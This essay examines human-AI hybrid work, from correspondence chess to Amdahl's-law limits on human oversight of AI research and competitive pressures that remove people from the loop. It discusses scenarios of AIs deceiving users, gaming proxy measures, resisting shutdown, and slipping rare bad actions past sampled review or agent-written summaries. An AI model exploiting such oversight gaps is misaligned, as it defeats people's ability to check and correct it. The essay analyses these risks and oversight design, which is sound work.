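People also directed the search. No computer can examine every continuation, so engines spend little time on lines that look bad early, and some of those lines are good. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes a bishop move from a 2017 game that appeared to lose a knight. Engines rejected it even after days of analysis. But when Edwards, an American correspondence player, entered the next few moves himself, up to White's sacrifice of a bishop to expose the black king,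 the engines rated White's position as winning. He thought of the idea partly because he had written a book about that sacrifice.

Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, directed his engine more systematically. He told Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that he sorted candidate moves by type of piece, played out the engine's suggestions, then made it analyse moves that neither he nor it had examined. He was ranked ninth in the country with a computer he had owned since 2008. He thought a player who bought a powerful computer and copied its moves could get a fairly good rating but would not reach the top.

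Engines that use neural networks to judge positions then removed much of the need for such direction. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Edwards says these engines changed everything. He used them to check his old correspondence games and found serious errors in almost all of the games. He now thinks his bishop move belongs to an earlier period, when a person could still win by doing better research.

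Opening preparation also came to depend less on the human player. Edwards used to study every game his opponents had played and look for weaknesses in their favourite openings. He won one game with a rook move that a respected opening book had left out. Players can now consult services that collect other users' computer analysis and a database that rates opening moves with a neural network. In the endgame, tables give the result with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so nobody needs to judge those positions.

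Players now put some of their knowledge into the engines. In a later interview on the podcast Back in America, Edwards described training his own neural networks on the best correspondence games. This helps him at first, but once a network has learned from those games, his recall of them is no longer needed.

### One ordinary win in about 300 games

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its world championship attracts experts who spend years on their games. If people still add something, it should show there. The last three finals look very different from the one before useful engines existed that Hans Berliner won in 1968 with 14 points from 16 games.

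| Final | Games finished | Draws | How the other games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 13 losses by one player, who seems to have forfeited most of his games; 4 other decisive games |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 10 wins because an opponent died |
| 34th, began December 2024 | about 57 of 105 | all | – |

Edwards won the 32nd final on a tie-break after four players finished with nine points each. He won two games. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one opponent apparently entered the wrong move, and the other gave up most of his games. Excluding the latter player's games, the article counts only one ordinary win in the remaining 120, by Sergey Osipov of Russia. The results show two more decisive games, which the article evidently didn't count as ordinary.

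The 33rd final produced no ordinary wins. All ten decisive games resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The ten players who gained these wins shared the title. By August 2026 the 34th final was just over half finished, "unfortunately all in draws", as Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Altogether that makes one ordinary win in about 300 games. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many other correspondence tournaments at around 98 per cent.

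Edwards has drawn two different conclusions from winning his title. In his magazine article, he denied that the best computers had simply prevailed and argued that a person who understands the machine can overcome it. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he admitted to "considerable fortune" and limited the "remaining main human hope" to positions with locked pawns, where a player can spend dozens of moves regrouping in pursuit of a small advantage.

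His example is a 119-move game against Osipov in the 32nd final. Edwards wanted to force one of Black's pawns to advance step by step, until White could break through on the other side of the board. His engines gave a dozen or more moves the same rating, so the ratings didn't show which ones served the plan. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn forward one square. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves, and a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards tried another way, and the game ended in a draw. He said he had spent thousands of hours on the game (Carter, 2022, *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*).

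The game is good evidence that a person can still supply a plan that an engine doesn't produce, but weak evidence that such plans win. The engines had rated the position as roughly equal, and the result was consistent with that rating.

Others doubt that the human contributes much. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, thinks that technical issues decided the title more than skill did. But Kasparov said in 2017 that a person with the right skills and an engine could beat the strongest computers. Morrow was sure in 2018 that AlphaZero, a neural-network program from Google's DeepMind, would not beat him if he had an engine. He may well have been right, but avoiding defeat is a much weaker achievement than winning. He also expected that players would soon be able to avoid losing altogether just by choosing safe openings.

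### Why the finals can't settle it

Everyone in these finals has an engine, so the results compare hybrids only with one another. The winner may be better at using engines or may have better hardware, but no unaided engine competes, so the results can't be used to measure what the person adds. Nobody appears to have published a match between an expert with an engine and the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. Two Hydra entries came close in 2005. The one with human help scored 4 points from 8 games and the one without scored 3½, but the first also had twice as many processors.

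Even a fair match would need many games to detect a small advantage for the expert's team. Suppose 98 per cent of games are draws and the expert's team wins three-quarters of the rest. It would average 0.505 points a game, compared with 0.5 for equal opponents. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,600 games, nearly twelve times as many as in a 17-player final.

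Starting games from unbalanced positions, as engine tournaments already do, could make the test more sensitive. A finer scoring system might also help. In November 2025 Nickel launched a 13-player trial of one in which a win counts 5–0, a draw with extra material 3–1, and an even draw 2–2. This could reveal small differences between players, though someone who is good at keeping an extra pawn isn't necessarily better at winning.

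The dispute also mixes two claims. The first is that people add nothing, so an engine would do just as well without its human partner on the same hardware. The second is that people may add something, but less than the same money spent on hardware would. Suppose an engine scores 50 points in 100 games against a copy of itself. If a full-time expert raised this to 50.5 and a second computer of the same cost raised it to 51, the first claim would be false and the second true.

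Correspondence chess gives mixed evidence on the second claim. Edwards used two servers that together examined nearly 100 million positions a second. He blames a poor Russian result in a team event mainly on sanctions that kept players from getting powerful computers. Yet three Russians were among the ten players who shared the next world title, and Morrow did well with a ten-year-old computer. When nearly every game is a draw, neither extra hardware nor a person can improve the score much.

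People can also make a hybrid worse, even though they could always copy the engine's first choice. One finalist lost a game because he entered the wrong move, which an engine connected directly to the server would not have done.

Entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence chess world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although nearly every game in the finals was a draw. Many players enjoy correspondence chess, so their continued participation doesn't show that humans improve the moves.

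### What applies outside chess

Most human contributions in chess corrected a particular weakness in the engines of the time, and they lost their value when someone fixed that weakness. This is likely to happen elsewhere. Skill with computers didn't protect the amateurs of 2005 for long either, although people often hold them up as a model for workers because they succeeded through that skill rather than mastery of chess.

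The speed of the decline is less likely to carry over from chess. Ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a team with strong human players could still finish well ahead of a powerful machine alone. The length of this long "cyborg period", to use Kulveit and Hadshar's term, depended on how quickly engines happened to improve.

Chess also has a limit on how well it can be played, which most work lacks. Two opponents who make no serious mistakes will draw, so once engines stop making such mistakes, a person can add nothing to the result. Medicine and alignment research are nowhere near that point, and an AI can be far better than people at them while still making plenty of mistakes to correct. Chess also has a clear score, so developers can test a change to an engine over thousands of games and know within days whether it helps. Mathematics with a proof checker and software with good tests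 are similar, so people may stop being useful there sooner than in work that takes years to judge.

Chess is almost no guide to how well hybrids would work as a hedge against advanced AI. The rules fix the goal, and no player has to worry that an engine is secretly trying to lose. A stronger engine is therefore a better partner, but an AI researcher with the wrong goals would become more dangerous as it became more capable.

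## What the human part costs in time and money

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, so a human-engine team loses nothing when the engine waits for the human. A coding agent may finish its part of a job in minutes, and the rest then takes as long as the person needs. Keeping people in a hybrid therefore takes time and costs money even when their work is good, and the slowdown relative to the AI alone grows as the AI gets faster.

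### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 working days. She spends 5 of them choosing the question, judging results and deciding what to do next, and the other 95 writing code and running experiments. If an AI does those 95 days of work 100 times as fast, it finishes in 0.95 days. The whole project then takes 5.95 days, about 17 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave her 5 days of work, so the project can't go more than 20 times as fast.

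Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If people keep a share *h* of the original working time and AI speeds up the rest *s* times, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the factor stays below 1/*h*.

| Human share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Limit |
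|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 67 | 167 | 200 |

Once the AI is 100 times faster, making it ten times faster again raises the project's speed only from 17 to just under 20 times its original pace. Cutting the researcher's work from five days to half a day instead raises it to 67 times. Anyone who wants to speed up the project will soon be more interested in reducing the researcher's part than in improving the AI.

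Her five days were 5 per cent of the original project and are 84 per cent of the faster one. Anthropic's employees are already in roughly this position, since in interactive sessions their agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If the agents were working for the rest of that time, making them infinitely fast would shorten the sessions by only a fifth.

The formula assumes that the person and the AI take turns and that her part takes as long as it did before. In practice it may take longer, because she has to understand work she didn't do. If she works from nine to five on weekdays, a request that arrives at a random time also waits about 15 hours on average until she can start on it, even if answering it takes a minute. Colleagues in other time zones can remove most of that delay, but each of them has to learn what the previous one knew.

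### Three ways to loosen the limit

If most of the five days goes into checking the AI's work, the researcher can check a sample instead. Checking one item in ten would cut five days of checking to half a day and raise the limit from 20 to 200. A single bad item would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting past her. If 20 items share the same fault, the chance that at least one of them is in her sample is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. It is a weak hedge because an AI with the wrong goals might behave badly only once, when it matters.

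Five people reviewing at the same time could also do the five days of checking in one day, which would raise the limit to 100. The company would still pay for five days of work. Each reviewer would see only a fifth of the project, so all of them may miss a fault that appears only when two parts are combined. They also can't divide up the decision about what the project is for.

The largest savings come from calling on a person only for rare decisions. Ten decisions of 24 minutes each add up to half a working day, so the limit is again 200. But each decision now covers what used to be ten days of work, and the researcher can't look at much of that in 24 minutes. She has to rely on a summary, usually written by an agent. If an agent also filters what reaches her, as at Anthropic, she'll never hear about the choices it wrongly classified as routine.

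### The budget test

Amdahl's law measures the human part in time. A comment under *Cyborg periods* proposes a test in money, which is to find the split of $1,000 between human labour and AI that gives a project the best result. In a field's human period, all the money should go to people. In its cyborg period, both should get some, and that would remain true even if the price of either changed about tenfold. In its AI period, all the money should go to AI, and moving a dollar to people would make the result worse, either because it leaves less for computing or because their advice adds noise.

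As in chess, a person has to add more than the same money would if spent on computing. A fair comparison includes all the costs on both sides. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, makes this point about the popular claim that AI does professional tasks a hundred times more cheaply. That figure includes only the cost of running the model and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work.

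OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives prices that can be used to try the test. By mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. One in ten used more than $7,000. Suppose the median researcher costs the company $2,000 a day and has one task to finish that would take a skilled person four to eight hours. She and her agents together cost $2,600 a day. If the company spent all of that on AI instead, it could buy 4.3 times as much AI as she uses.

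More than half of the tasks of this size that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. If all those interventions were necessary, the agents alone would succeed less than half as often, so the extra computing would have to more than double their success rate to replace the person. Repeated attempts might achieve this where a reliable test can identify the attempt that worked, but not if every attempt starts from the same misunderstanding of what the person wanted.

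The person doesn't have to stay all day. Half an hour of her time costs $125, which would otherwise buy 21 per cent more work from the AI agents. More than half of successes have involved some human help, so half an hour of it is very probably worth more than the extra AI work. At current prices, the best split of the budget therefore still includes some human time, though perhaps much less than a full day. If AI became ten times cheaper, the same $125 would triple the agents' work, and it would be much less clear whether her half hour was worth more.

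For a researcher who uses $7,000 of AI a day, half an hour of their own time costs less than 2 per cent of that amount. Where AI spending is heaviest, a little human attention is relatively cheap, although the time it takes may still matter.

Even when AI does everything better, people can still tell a well-aligned system what they want. The comment leaves open whether that case belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period. For a hedge, this human input matters more than the rest of the budget, and it may take very little time or money.

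### How much people still do in late 2026

AI companies publish counts of code changes, tasks and hours, which give only a rough idea of *h*. The best-known figure is from Google DeepMind, where about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that by September AI was completing 91.3 per cent of the code changes submitted inside the company, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code had involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the agent several times or rewrote central parts themselves.

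The 88 per cent figure is a share of changes and gives little indication of how much time people spent on them. A change counts the same whether someone sent three one-line messages or spent a day rewriting it. The figure is therefore consistent with very different speed-ups. Suppose an average change used to take four hours. If people now spend ten minutes on each of the 88 per cent, *h*, the share of the original time that people still spend, is about 4 per cent and the limit is a 27-fold speed-up. If they spend two hours on each, *h* is 44 per cent and the limit is about 2.3-fold.

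Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) points towards the slower case. In October the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, although AI was taking over some components. Yet the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview appeared on 29 November, so things may have changed since October. AI could also be contributing a great deal to each new model while the slowest steps still limit the overall speed.

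Individual jobs can speed up much more than whole organisations. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* mentions a complex code migration that agents and developers finished six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. By Amdahl's law, the steps that did not speed up could have made up at most a sixth of the original time.

Code output is a worse guide. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in code output for the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reasons that if the rest of the work used to take half the time, and every piece of code needs a matching amount of it, then output can't more than double, even if writing code takes no time. An eightfold rise would be possible only if the rest used to take no more than an eighth of the time. More probably, engineers now write code that they wouldn't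 have bothered with before. One suggestion in the discussion of his post is that teams test more product ideas because testing has become easier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

METR has also tried to measure the pace of research, by spending eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate on one capability index as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

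If AI supplies 80 per cent of a doubling in pace, the work goes about 1.8 times as fast as before, so the parts AI hasn't sped up can have taken at most 56 per cent of the original time. Those parts include waiting for training runs as well as human work, so the human share could be a good deal lower. Evidence on this exists, but readers can't see it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR did say that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

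For work outside AI research, the Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent.

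A client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed, so someone has to check them all. Suppose checking takes 10 per cent of the original working time and a freelancer redoes every failure from scratch. If *p* is the agent's success rate, the human time left is

0.10 + (1 − *p*).

Trying the best agent of October 2025 first would have wasted time, because people would still have spent 107.5 per cent of the original time on the work. With Fable 5.2 the figure is about 69 per cent, and the work can go up to 1.5 times as fast. At a success rate of 99 per cent, people would spend 11 per cent of the original time, nearly all of it on checking. As agents get better, the cost of the human part comes to depend mainly on how quickly people can check the results, or on whether they have to check them at all.

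### Two algorithms from the autumn of 2026

Theoretical computer science offers an example of AI doing the hardest part of the work. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A telephone company faces this problem when it wants to connect every house with the least cable. The algorithm makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible links, a combination researchers had sought for decades.

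The paper's three human authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The human part can still take most of the time, even when the model supplies all the main ideas. If the model had needed a day to find the ideas and the authors had needed two weeks to verify them and write them up, the human work would have taken 93 per cent of the total time. A model that found the ideas in an hour would have brought the paper forward by less than a day.

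Anthropic's result from the month before took even less human work. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition can be met in up to three ways. With *n* choices there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred choices. Most researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time any algorithm needs for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed positive number *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis by describing an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

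For that step, Claude was a purely artificial system. The spanning-tree paper is the work of a hybrid, because its human authors were needed to produce a result that other researchers can read and trust. But the two discoveries are very similar and differ mostly in what happened afterwards. OpenAI released its own refutation of the hypothesis with a proof that the Lean program had checked. Lean can therefore take over most of the verification as well, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

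According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days of OpenAI's announcement. These were useful for anyone who wanted to understand the result, but the theorem was already established. Simplifying and clarifying a discovery is now optional, and it slows discovery only if somebody insists on waiting for it.

So for discovery itself, the budget test would now assign very little of the budget to people on problems like these. But both cases are successes, and researchers rarely publish papers about problems on which a model ran for a week and found nothing. A researcher who can tell which problems a model is likely to solve might still save a great deal of computing.

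### Whether the rest can be automated

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two opposing views from that time. Some observers expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The second view is hard to defend after the autumn of 2026. A more modest version of it is that AI will take over most of the work, but judgement, verification and physical work will keep the human share well above zero.

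OpenAI's data partly support this. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August. The company also expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. This follows from Amdahl's law and would happen even if those tasks were shrinking.

People's advantage in judgement looks less secure than it did a year ago. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments, which researchers often call taste. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, had a fixed coding agent run them, and drew conclusions. Claude used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On tasks like these, having a person choose the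 experiments would more than double the computing bill, on top of the cost of her time. The tasks came with a question already set, though, and choosing the question may be harder to automate or score.

Software can already do much of the verification in mathematics and programming, but most other fields lack such checkers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents in science, describes validation as the new bottleneck now that agents can produce many plausible hypotheses. Huxiu adds that there is no ready-made test for a new AI model design or a trade-off between values. If developers let AI grade itself on a substitute measure, it may learn to exploit the measure while its real ability declines. These limits on automated checking are the best reason to expect people to keep doing some of the work, but only if they can judge such things themselves. Where they can't,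 their review causes delay and provides little protection.

Margondai and colleagues list other human advantages, including reliability over long tasks and knowing when one might be wrong. Much of their evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that the human advantage has been shrinking on one benchmark after another. Their more recent figure for robots, from the Stanford AI Index for 2026, is a success rate of only 12 per cent on real household tasks. Laboratories that need someone to handle samples or repair equipment will probably keep employing people for some time, but to carry out instructions rather than choose them.

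Forecasts of full automation can hide how much the last few per cent matter. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it is automated by the end of that year. "Nearly all" could mean 95 per cent or 99.5 per cent. Research could then go at most 20 or 200 times faster, respectively, which would cut a year's work to about two and a half weeks or two days.

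Physical delays slow purely artificial systems as well as hybrids. According to Huxiu, training a large model takes months and building a data centre takes years. Suppose unavoidable physical delays take up 20 per cent of the original time and human work takes up another 5 per cent. A purely artificial system could then go at most 5 times as fast as before, and the hybrid at most 1 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 4 times. Without physical delays, the hybrid would still have a limit of 20 times, while the purely artificial system would have none. People therefore reduce the maximum speed most in work done entirely on a computer, such as proving theorems or writing software. They reduce it much less where physical processes also cause delays, and not at all if they can make their decisions while a training run is still going.

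## Whether competition removes the human part

If AI makes a research project four times as fast with people involved and five times as fast without them, a company that keeps people involved will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Several writers on AI risk conclude that competition will eventually push people out of hybrids, even where keeping them would be safer for everyone.

### The selection argument

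The argument's premise is that, past some point, people slow a hybrid down or make its results worse. Companies without them therefore grow faster. Customers, investors and computing power move to those companies, and the remaining hybrids have to remove their own people or keep shrinking as a share of the economy.

Suppose the resources of all hybrids together, *H*, grow at one steady rate and those of all purely artificial systems, *A*, grow at a higher one. If *d* is the gap between the two rates, then after *t* years

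*H*/*A* = (*H*<sub>0</sub>/*A*<sub>0</sub>) × exp(−*dt*),

where *H*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>0</sub> are the starting amounts. The ratio halves every 0.69/*d* years.

| Growth gap *d*, per year | Time for the ratio to halve | Time for hybrids to fall from 90% to 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 88 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 7 weeks | 10.5 months |

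A small saving can produce the first of these gaps. If a company has $1 million of capital, makes a profit of $100,000 a year and reinvests it all, it grows by 10 per cent a year. An otherwise identical rival that saves $50,000 a year by dismissing its human reviewers grows by 15 per cent, and *d* is a little under 0.05. At that pace, governments would have decades to respond.

The gap widens when everything grows faster. If a hybrid always grows at four-fifths of its rival's rate, *d* is 0.05 when the rival's rate is 0.25 a year, but 1 when it is 5. The same proportional slowdown therefore hurts hybrids far more during rapid AI progress.

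The formula gives only the hybrids' relative size. Hybrids growing at 3 per cent a year would double in size in about 23 years even if their share of the economy collapsed. They shrink in absolute terms only if their rivals take something they need, such as customers, electricity or land.

It also assumes that *d* stays positive. During a cyborg period, when human-AI teams beat both people and AI alone, *d* is negative and competition favours hybrids. In chess, competition would have kept people in the teams until engines alone played as well as the teams, and then pushed them out.

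Hybrids can also disappear much faster than the formula suggests, because companies copy one another. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes in a population, separates the two effects. If *z* is a company's human share and *w* is the factor by which the company grows, the change in the average human share is

(Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average growth factor. The first term is negative if companies with more human work grow more slowly. The second measures how much companies change their own human share.

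Suppose two companies are the same size, and people do 40 per cent of the work in one and 10 per cent in the other. Over a year the first grows by 10 per cent and the second by 30 per cent. The average human share, weighted by size, falls from 25 per cent to 23.75. If the first company also copies the second by cutting its human share to 30 per cent, the average falls to about 19. Nearly four-fifths of the total drop comes from this imitation, so competition can remove people from the work even if no hybrid company goes out of business.

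### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the argument in its broadest form. He points out that natural selection requires individuals that differ, later generations that resemble earlier ones, and differences that affect how fast each kind spreads, but the individuals need not have genes or even be alive. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different purposes, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly.

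Hendrycks expects companies to hand control to AI gradually. At first, people check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, the company stops checking to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He expects competitors to overtake companies and countries that resist.

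He considers whether AIs would still want people in a group for variety, since groups whose members think differently often decide better. He accepts that they might at first. But a jury is more accurate than one expert only if its members are competent, and he doubts that people would improve a group of much more capable AIs, any more than toddlers would improve a jury of adults.

The analogy is mostly right about questions with a correct answer. A less accurate partner can still improve a pooled judgement, as the surveyor did, but this gets harder as the AI improves. The analogy is weaker when the question is what people want. A toddler would make a poor juror but is still the best source on whether she is hungry. A company therefore has a reason to consult people, though it may not need to do so often.

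Hendrycks also makes the stronger claim that selection will favour selfish AIs. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and spread. He argues that selection will also favour AIs that are hard to switch off or that deceive their users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and extends it to AIs that help build more intelligent successors whose workings people understand less.

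His definition of selfishness, however, is broad enough to include any behaviour, intended or not, that helps an AI spread at others' expense. An AI that takes over someone's job is therefore often selfish merely because it does the job well. This makes the claim that selection favours selfish AIs partly true by definition. The claim is alarming only if selection favours deception and power-seeking in particular.

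People also have some say in which AIs spread. Breeders have selected dogs for tameness for thousands of years, and customers and regulators could similarly reject AIs that deceive them. Hendrycks replies that people can select only for what they can see, so an AI that merely appears useful may spread as easily as one that is useful. This is a serious problem for using hybrids as a hedge, which depends on the people in them noticing the difference.

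His historical evidence is that developers have already given up safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue used to play chess, whereas the neural networks that replaced such programs are far more capable and far harder to understand. This shows that competition can remove a property that makes AI safer. It doesn't show that AIs have become selfish, but the argument about hybrids doesn't depend on that, because perfectly obedient AIs could also replace people who cost more than they contribute.

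### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI disobeying them. The paper argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because neither could function without them. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A person can buy coffee because thousands of others earn a living supplying it and her own work gives her the money.

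If AI replaces human workers, they lose their wages and the power to strike. Voting and consumer choice may survive formally but have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can't compete at all.

Two of their other mechanisms would widen the growth gap. First, employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow many rules about it, while few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI. A government could reduce this part of *d* by moving taxes from wages to AI. Second, people stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. If medical students avoid radiology because they think software will soon do it, there will be fewer and perhaps less skilled radiologists, and hospitals will have more reason to buy the software.

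"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies to support everyone else, people would depend on governments that no longer depended on them. They compare such governments to oil states, which can fund themselves from oil and so have less need to answer to taxpayers. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders. The comparison is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that democracies would fail, since a country that starts with strong courts and elections might keep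 them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a serious accident could lead governments to stop development long before the process was complete. But a pause would leave the competitive pressure in place for existing AI. AI has also continued to advance quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so anyone relying on an interruption has to say what would cause it.

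### Share trading and missile defence

The clearest cases of people being removed because they are too slow are in finance and weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash of light, so a firm that asked someone to approve each trade would nearly always act after its competitors. Investors with longer horizons also gain from acting on news before others do. The danger became obvious in May 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in the American stock market.

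People in trading firms still decide which strategies to run and how much money to risk, and exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. Programs now make the individual trading decisions, but people keep some control over the limits within which the programs operate. Whether that control is adequate depends on how much damage a program can do before it reaches a limit.

Missile defence leaves people a little more to do. The systems that Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss detect an incoming rocket and calculate how to shoot it down, and the operator has a few seconds to accept or override the plan. The US military was also planning to move operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and intervenes if something goes wrong. An operator might manage this with one weapon, but probably not with fifty during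 an attack.

These examples date from the early 2010s, well before language models, and the programs mostly followed fixed procedures. So companies and armies removed people from fast decisions even when the machines were much less intelligent than people. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the same wherever the stakes are high, opponents are trying to win, and acting quickly gives an advantage. Corporate takeovers and cyber defence could fit this description. Designing a bridge mostly doesn't, because the bridge is still worth building if approval takes an extra week.

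### Legal duties and liability

A government can require that a human take part in a decision. If the law says that a doctor must sign every diagnosis, a clinic can't gain customers by leaving the doctor out. Such a law protects the doctor's job. It protects her influence only if she has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse, and doesn't just sign whatever appears on the screen.

The penalty has to outweigh the advantage of cheating. Suppose inspectors catch an illegal purely artificial company *k* times a year on average, and each time it loses a fraction *f* of its resources. The penalty removes the growth advantage, on average, if

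*kf* ≥ *d*.

With a gap of 0.05, catching one offender in ten each year and taking half of what it has is enough to deter companies. With a gap of 1, even confiscating everything would work only if inspectors typically caught offenders within a year. During rapid AI progress, an unchanged law could therefore stop deterring companies.

Liability is more flexible because it lets companies decide where people are useful. If an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year, and one in a thousand causes $50,000 of damage, the company owes $5 million a year. Reviewers who catch half the bad decisions save the company $2.5 million, so it has reason to employ them if they cost less than that. If a better AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, the same reviewers save only $250,000, and most of them will probably lose their jobs.

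That may be a sensible outcome for ordinary errors, but it fails for catastrophes. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such damage. Companies can also move to countries with weaker rules or lobby to change the rules at home. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies' influence over governments to grow with their profits.

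### Customers who want a person

Some customers will pay for a human even when a machine does the work better. Correspondence chess still attracts players although engines choose better moves, and many people would rather have a priest or a live musician than a flawless imitation. In these cases the person is part of what the customer is buying, so a business that replaces that person with a machine is selling a different product.

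This preference protects jobs, perhaps many of them, but it gives people little influence over anything else. A popular musician, for example, has no control over how companies train AI. The preference may also weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to the growing number of people who have AI romantic partners or describe a chatbot as a close friend. If people accept a machine as a friend, they may accept one for most services.

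Customers could help keep humans in control, and not only in work, by insisting on products that people direct, as some shoppers insist on fair wages for coffee growers. They would need reliable labels, since nobody can tell from a finished piece of software who decided what it should do. They would also need enough money to influence companies, which would be a problem if they had lost their wages to AI.

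### Owning the machines

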